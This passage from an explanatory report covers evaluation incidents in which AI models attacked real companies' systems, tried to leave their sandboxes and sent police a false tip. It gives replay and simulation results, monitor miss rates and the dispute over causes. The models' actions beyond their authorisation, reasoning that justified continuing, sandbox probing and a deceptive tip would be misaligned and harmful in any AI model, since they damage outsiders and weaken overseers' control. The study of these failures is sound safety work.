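The researchers also edited the records before restarting the models, to find out what would have stopped them. With Opus 4.7, the important question was permission. Asked during the attack, it answered that the target was a real company 89 per cent of the time and that it was authorised to access the system 75 per cent of the time. The table gives the share of replays in which it took any action against the real company:

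| Added to the record | Opus 4.7 acted against the company (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69 |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67 |
| A notice on the company's system that access is not permitted | 23 |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

Most of the remaining actions after the notice only read information.

Mythos 5 was harder to stop. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, clearer signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. It still acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, the same rate as before. Telling it outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing by its original route, but in 22 per cent of replays it then searched for a simulated way to publish.

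Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing in its input was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped 40 per cent of the time. A limit that an operator states only at the start of a run as long as this one, which had nearly 2,000 actions, may therefore not hold.

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run on its own, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly identified only about 1 per cent as real. Part of this gap may be due to attention, since the copies had only one question to answer and the running model had a task to finish. But the running model's reasoning failed to address whether the results were real in only 27 per cent of cases, and in 72 per cent it described them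 as part of the simulation.

### Repeating the exercise in simulation

Four incidents are too few to measure a tendency, so Anthropic built two simulated versions and tested eight models on them. In the first, the model could get the flag only by going outside the stated limits of the exercise. The researchers counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. In the second, the model had ordinary programming work that it could not complete without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

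| Model | Severely harmful action in the exercise (%) | Tried to leave the sandbox (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21 | 56 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.7 | 22 | 48 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33 | 0 |

As Anthropic emphasises, its two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in both columns. But in the first column they did no better than Opus 4.7, the model that had knowingly continued to attack a real company, so Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than one stage in a steady improvement. The fall in attempts to leave the sandbox is more convincing evidence of improvement. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model on that measure too, although Sonnet 4.6 had a higher rate.

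The percentages come from an exercise run by an automated auditor that tried to provoke bad behaviour, so they don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. Nobody knows how often real users set an impossible task with unclear limits.

A more basic problem is that the tests took place in a simulation, so they can't show how often a model would mistake a real system for a simulated one, which is the mistake the incidents depended on. In every run where Mythos 5 did severe harm, its reasoning described either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated.

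### The dispute over the cause

In July, Anthropic blamed the test set-up more than the models' own tendencies, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been given false information, and the company thought it was arguably reasonable for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones.

By 31 August, Anthropic had changed its position. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* quotes a statement in which the company blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The September assessment describes the alignment issues as biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, in which it tends to pursue the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims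 about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. It still holds that none of the incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network, and that they are more severe cases of known problems. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal beyond its task or hiding what it had done.

Others still see mainly a failure of containment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that one partner built all four tests, and describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four independent model failures. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, reached a similar conclusion the day after the July report.

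The failure of containment explains how the models could do harm, but not why Mythos 5 continued after its reasoning had identified the danger. In a separate case, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. That case is hard to attribute to a faulty connection, because the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

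Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 also suggests that the model itself contributed to the problem. The company trained two versions, one of them partly on deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It released the other version, which employees found much more usable, but now considers it a mistake to have left those tasks out. In a later experiment, a version with more of this training averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic found no single root cause, but suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one.

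Members of Congress have focused on what Anthropic disclosed. In a letter to the company's chief executive on 2 September, Casar (2026), a member of the House of Representatives, called its reply to an earlier request for information insufficient. Anthropic had not released the logs or said how often its models had acted outside their authorised environments in the past year. Casar noted that the earliest known incident had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in the reply suggested that Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Casar also asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

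Casar also objected that outsiders could not check Anthropic's claim that its public safeguards would have prevented the incidents. The September assessment provides some of the missing evidence and includes the Mythos 5 transcript. According to the assessment, the filters that block hacking requests would have stopped the three main incidents, but Claude Code's auto mode would have refused 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's and only 7 per cent of the research model's.

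Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, but about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the model's reasoning from the transcript. The argument in that reasoning that everything was simulated had led this monitor to miss actions as well.

METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings yet. In October it released Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but this was a more limited review based only on Anthropic's internal risk report from August.

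### A false tip to the police

On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In one, a model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The message began, "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

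According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. One page was about an unsolved killing and had a form for tips, which the model used to send a false one. The task required the live web, so the cause was a gap in the instructions and the model's poor judgement, not an unexpected connection.

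The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police still criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.
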